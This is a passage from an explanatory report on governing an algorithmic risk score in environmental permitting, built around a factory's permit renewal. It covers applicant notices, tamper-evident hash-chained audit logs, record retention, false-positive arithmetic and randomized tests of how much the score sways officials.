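> We propose to renew your air permit with two new conditions: weekly filter-pressure readings in spray booth 3 and quarterly monitoring reports. Ana Ruiz proposed the conditions, and Paul Doyle approved the draft. In November 2026, our inspector found that six weeks of pressure readings were missing. Our records also show that the monitoring report due on January 30, 2026, arrived on February 3, and the one due on July 31 arrived on August 4. Ms. Ruiz also saw a computer-generated risk score of 0.82 for your factory. We check the full compliance history of any facility that scores 0.60 or more. The late reports and a 2024 coating violation raised your score. About half of past facilities with similar scores committed a serious violation within two years. The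 score does not mean that you have broken a rule, and we may not refuse or restrict a permit because of it. You have until May 5 to tell us if any of these facts is wrong, and you may ask for the records we used. If we do not hear from you, we will decide on the evidence we have. You can challenge the final permit through the state's appeal process.

The exact dates let the factory match the late reports to the website failure. If the office had cited only a "poor reporting history," the factory could hardly have known what to check. Owners of hazardous-waste facilities in California receive an itemized list, so they can dispute their scores in a similar way.

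Canada's directive requires a refusal letter to contain similar information. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, which Canada's procurement department published for an AI assistant that helps staff with pay problems, lists the required contents in full. But a letter sent with the decision would have reached the factory too late to stop the quarterly condition.

### What each log entry records

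The software logs every event, such as a new score, an opened document or an edited draft. The table shows the fields a log entry can have, with examples from several entries in the factory's case.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 48,213; March 9, 2027, 10:16:04, from the office's central clock |
| Case and event | Factory renewal; score opened |
| Person or service | Ana Ruiz, own login |
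| Model and threshold | Version 3.2; threshold 0.60, with the name of the manager who approved it |
| Inputs | A saved copy of every value the model used, with its source and date |
| Output | 0.82 and the model's explanation |
| What the screen showed | A saved image, including colors and warnings |
| Views | Application, stack test and inspection report opened before the score, with times |
| Edits | Quarterly reports added on March 9 at 10:41; deleted on April 23, with both versions of the text |
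| Decision | Old and new status, legal ground, evidence, reasons, agreement or disagreement with the score, and approver |
| Notice and reply | Sent April 5, delivery confirmed April 6, reply received April 19 |
| Hashes | Fingerprints of this entry and the previous one |

Without the saved inputs, nobody could have reproduced the 0.82 after the data steward corrected the two dates. The office also has to save the screen image, because a red banner and a small gray number can affect an official differently. The viewing times are weaker evidence, since an official who had a document open for 50 minutes may have been reading it carefully or may have been away from the desk.

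The log should also cover decisions about the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends recording approvals and waivers alongside technical events. It notes that organizations often keep this information in separate configuration files, tracking tools and email threads, where investigators struggle to put it in order. If the office lowers its threshold from 0.70 to 0.60, the log should record who approved the change and why, because the change may explain why a factory that would have avoided extra scrutiny in January received it in March.

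PSPC's assessment is a useful checklist. The department promises that its audit trail will identify the exact system version and the authorized decision-maker, and that it will log overrides. It answered no when asked whether it would link decision points in the system's logic to legislation or policy, and whether it would have a recourse process for people who want to challenge a decision. The project still received the 15% deduction from its risk score. A permit office should not treat the other safeguards as a substitute for these two, because an applicant needs to know the legal ground for a decision and have a way to contest the decision.

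Formal standards for such logs are nearly ready. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI system logging had reached its final draft and that a European counterpart was out for comment. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the international standard as under publication and says it covers common requirements for logging events and a supporting information model. The office can use it for the log's general structure, but will probably still have to specify permit details such as the legal ground.

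### Append-only storage and hash chains

In append-only storage, the software can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Someone who makes a mistake adds a correction, and both entries remain.

A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a formula computes from a piece of data, and changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes access controls for AI agents, uses a common formula called SHA-256 in this way:

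hash of entry 42 = SHA-256(hash of entry 41, the number 42, contents of entry 42)

Suppose an official rewrites entry 42 to add a better reason for a refusal. The entry's contents no longer match its stored hash. If the official replaces that hash too, it no longer matches the copy of the old hash in entry 43.

A database administrator with full access could recompute every hash from entry 42 onward and leave no visible break in the chain. *aiAuthZ* notes that only a copy of a hash kept somewhere else can reveal this. The office could send its latest hash and entry number to the state auditor every night. The auditor's copy would also reveal the removal of the newest entries, which a simple chain can't detect, as *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges about its own log. Entries written since the last nightly copy would still be vulnerable, so the office should send the hash immediately after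 any adverse decision.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a signed log that an organization keeps itself and periodically registers with an outside service, so none of this requires a public blockchain. It also warns that signatures can expose staff to pressure. The permit office needs real names on its decisions, but it can let only auditors and courts see the minute-by-minute viewing records.

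Hash chains cannot prove that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging AI agents, excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it. If Doyle mentions the score to Ruiz in the corridor before she writes her first view, the log will still show that she wrote it before seeing the score. The office can catch some technical gaps by comparing totals. If the score table holds 1,000 scores, the log should hold 1,000 score entries.

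A hash also can't make an entry true, so if Ruiz had invented a reason, the chain would still preserve it. But a good log can protect honest officials as well as applicants. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an earlier system, PeerReview, whose signed logs could disprove a false accusation against a computer that had behaved correctly. Ruiz could similarly use the log to show that she had relied on the inspection report for the weekly readings before she saw any score.

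### Retention, confidentiality and the court's copy

The renewed permit lasts until July 2032. The factory will have to apply again by January 2032, and the office then has 18 months to decide. If that decision leads to a two-year appeal, someone may need the 2027 log in mid-2035. The EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but the office should keep this one for at least eight years, and longer if a case is still open.

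The office must also keep the model. Before Canada amended its directive in June 2025 (a change summarized in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of any proprietary software they used. Departments also had to keep the right to test the software for an audit or court case and to let outside experts examine it. A state office could put the same terms in its contract so that it can still rerun version 3.2 if the vendor replaces it.

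Some of the saved material will be confidential, such as the factory's paint formulas or an employee's personal details. The office can encrypt the contents of each entry separately and give each reader keys only to the entries they may see. *aiAuthZ* also describes how to erase confidential contents without breaking the chain. The entry's hash covers a fingerprint of the contents, so the software can erase the encrypted contents after the retention period and keep the fingerprint.

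The hash of a short entry can reveal its contents. A score from 0.00 to 1.00 has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. The office can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it and keeping that value secret.

For an appeal, a records officer exports the case from the log to the administrative record. The export contains a readable timeline, the score as Ruiz saw it, the model's explanation, the notice, the reply and both versions of the draft. It also contains the hashes, which the court's expert can check against the auditor's copies.

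Lawyers may object, as EPA did with its impact assessments, to including the first view because it is an internal opinion from before the decision. The office should still disclose the first view whenever it takes an adverse action, because that view is the applicant's best evidence of what the score changed. If state law prevents that, the office should at least let the auditor and the court read it.

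### How many flags are wrong

Suppose the office receives 1,000 renewal applications in a year, and 50 come from facilities with serious problems. The model correctly flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No serious problem | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 95 (about 70%) are wrong, even though the model correctly classifies 80% of the facilities with a serious problem and 90% of the others. Facilities without a serious problem outnumber those with one by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

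The score is still useful for deciding where to look. If the office picked 135 files at random, it would expect to find about 7 serious problems, compared with 40 in the 135 flagged files. But a permit writer who treats a flag as proof will be wrong more than twice as often as right. The 865 unflagged files also contain 10 serious problems, so permit writers can't skip the ordinary review of those files.

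If a higher threshold lowered detection to 60% and false alarms to 4%, the office would have 68 flags, 38 of them wrong. It would spare 57 more innocent facilities a closer check but miss 20 serious problems instead of 10. Since a flag leads only to a few hours of extra reading, the lower threshold may be the better choice.

### Testing whether the score changes decisions

The office can measure how much the score influences officials by hiding it in about half of all files, chosen at random. The selection should include both flagged and unflagged files. If the office hid only high scores, officials would know that an empty panel meant a high score.

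Permit writers record their first views in every file, then see the score in half of the files and propose a decision in every one. The office counts these proposals as the test results, then reveals the hidden scores before it sends any notice. An official who then wants to change a proposal must record why. This order ensures that staff eventually see every real warning and that an applicant's reply can't reveal a hidden score during the test.

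Suppose 68 of the 135 flagged files have a visible score and 67 a hidden one. Officials propose refusal in about 35% of the first group and 20% of the second. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 68 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 67) ≈ 0.15, or 15 points.

The true effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 30 points. The office would need four years of similar results to cut the margin to about 7 points, and almost nine years to cut it to 5. An office with 200 applications a year would have about 27 flags and a margin of about 33 points after one year. Small offices could run the test together, as long as they used the same model, threshold and screen. They should also count added conditions, requests for information and days of waiting, because an office may refuse few permits and still burden many applicants.

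The Dane County bail trial had about 1,900 cases, so it could detect a smaller effect. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the judge agreed with the tool's recommendation 5.6 points more often after seeing it, plus or minus about 4 points. In their case counts, the overall rate of cash bail barely changed, from about 25% without the tool to 26% with it, because two opposite changes almost canceled out. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the rate rose from 43% to 52%, and where it recommended release without cash bail, the rate fell from 15% to 11%. A permit office therefore needs to compare decisions made with and without the score separately for flagged and unflagged files.

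The office should also randomize by facility instead of by application. Otherwise Ruiz might see a factory's score in one application and remember it when the factory's next application arrives with the score hidden. Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized by family in the child-protection trial they report in *Better Together?*. Workers in that trial could choose whether to look at the score, and they looked in at least 73% of decisions. If permit writers have the same choice, the office should count every file with an available score in the visible group, even if the permit writer didn't look at it. Officials who skip the score may have easier files, so leaving those files out would distort the comparison.

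Because of the selective labels problem, a difference in refusals between the two groups does not show whether the extra refusals are right. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can still estimate how the score changes the number of errors, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average.

For example, imagine 100 flagged files in each group. With the score hidden, officials approve 80 permits, and 16 of those facilities later commit serious violations. With the score visible, they approve 65, and 12 of those facilities commit serious violations. Of the 15 extra refusals, about 4 were justified, and about 11 were of facilities that would have complied. Estimating this split takes even more files than estimating the refusal gap, because serious violations are rarer than refusals.

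### Cost, delay and gaming

Most of the cost is staff time, since storing a few dozen log entries per case is cheap. If a first view takes 10 minutes, 1,000 take about 167 hours. If the closer check takes three hours, 135 flagged files take 405 hours, 285 of them spent on facilities without a serious problem. The total of 572 hours is about a third of one employee's working year. The office looks closely at 40 of the 50 serious problems.

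The three-hour checks can cause much longer delays for factories late in the queue if only one person does them. A specialist who finishes two flagged files a week needs more than 15 months for all 135, which is most of the 18 months that federal rules allow for a decision. The office can avoid this by having each permit writer do the check during the normal review. It should also compare waiting times for flagged and unflagged applicants every month.

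Applicants will try to lower their scores once they know what raises them. Some of the changes they make will be welcome, such as a factory filing its reports on time. The office should worry more about an owner who moves the business to a new company to escape its compliance history, or who keeps fewer records so that inspectors find fewer problems. The data steward can link old and new companies at the same site, and random checks of low-scoring facilities would help reveal missing records.

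ACUS's *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) says that agencies' duty to give reasons may require more openness about an AI system when they decide individual cases, while the risk of gaming can justify disclosing less in enforcement. A permit renewal is an individual case, so the factory should receive its own score, the facts behind it and any recalculation. The office can still withhold the model's full weights from the public if it lets the auditor and the court examine them.

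Officials can game the system too. A busy permit writer might record "renew" as the first view in every file, open each document only so that the log shows it was opened, and paste in standard reasons. The manager can catch some of this by comparing entries across files and having a second official review a random sample. Tracking who benefits from overrides also matters, because *Man and machine* cites sentencing research in which defendants' race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when decisions departed from the algorithm's advice. In a permit office, overrides might similarly favor large firms with lawyers over small workshops.
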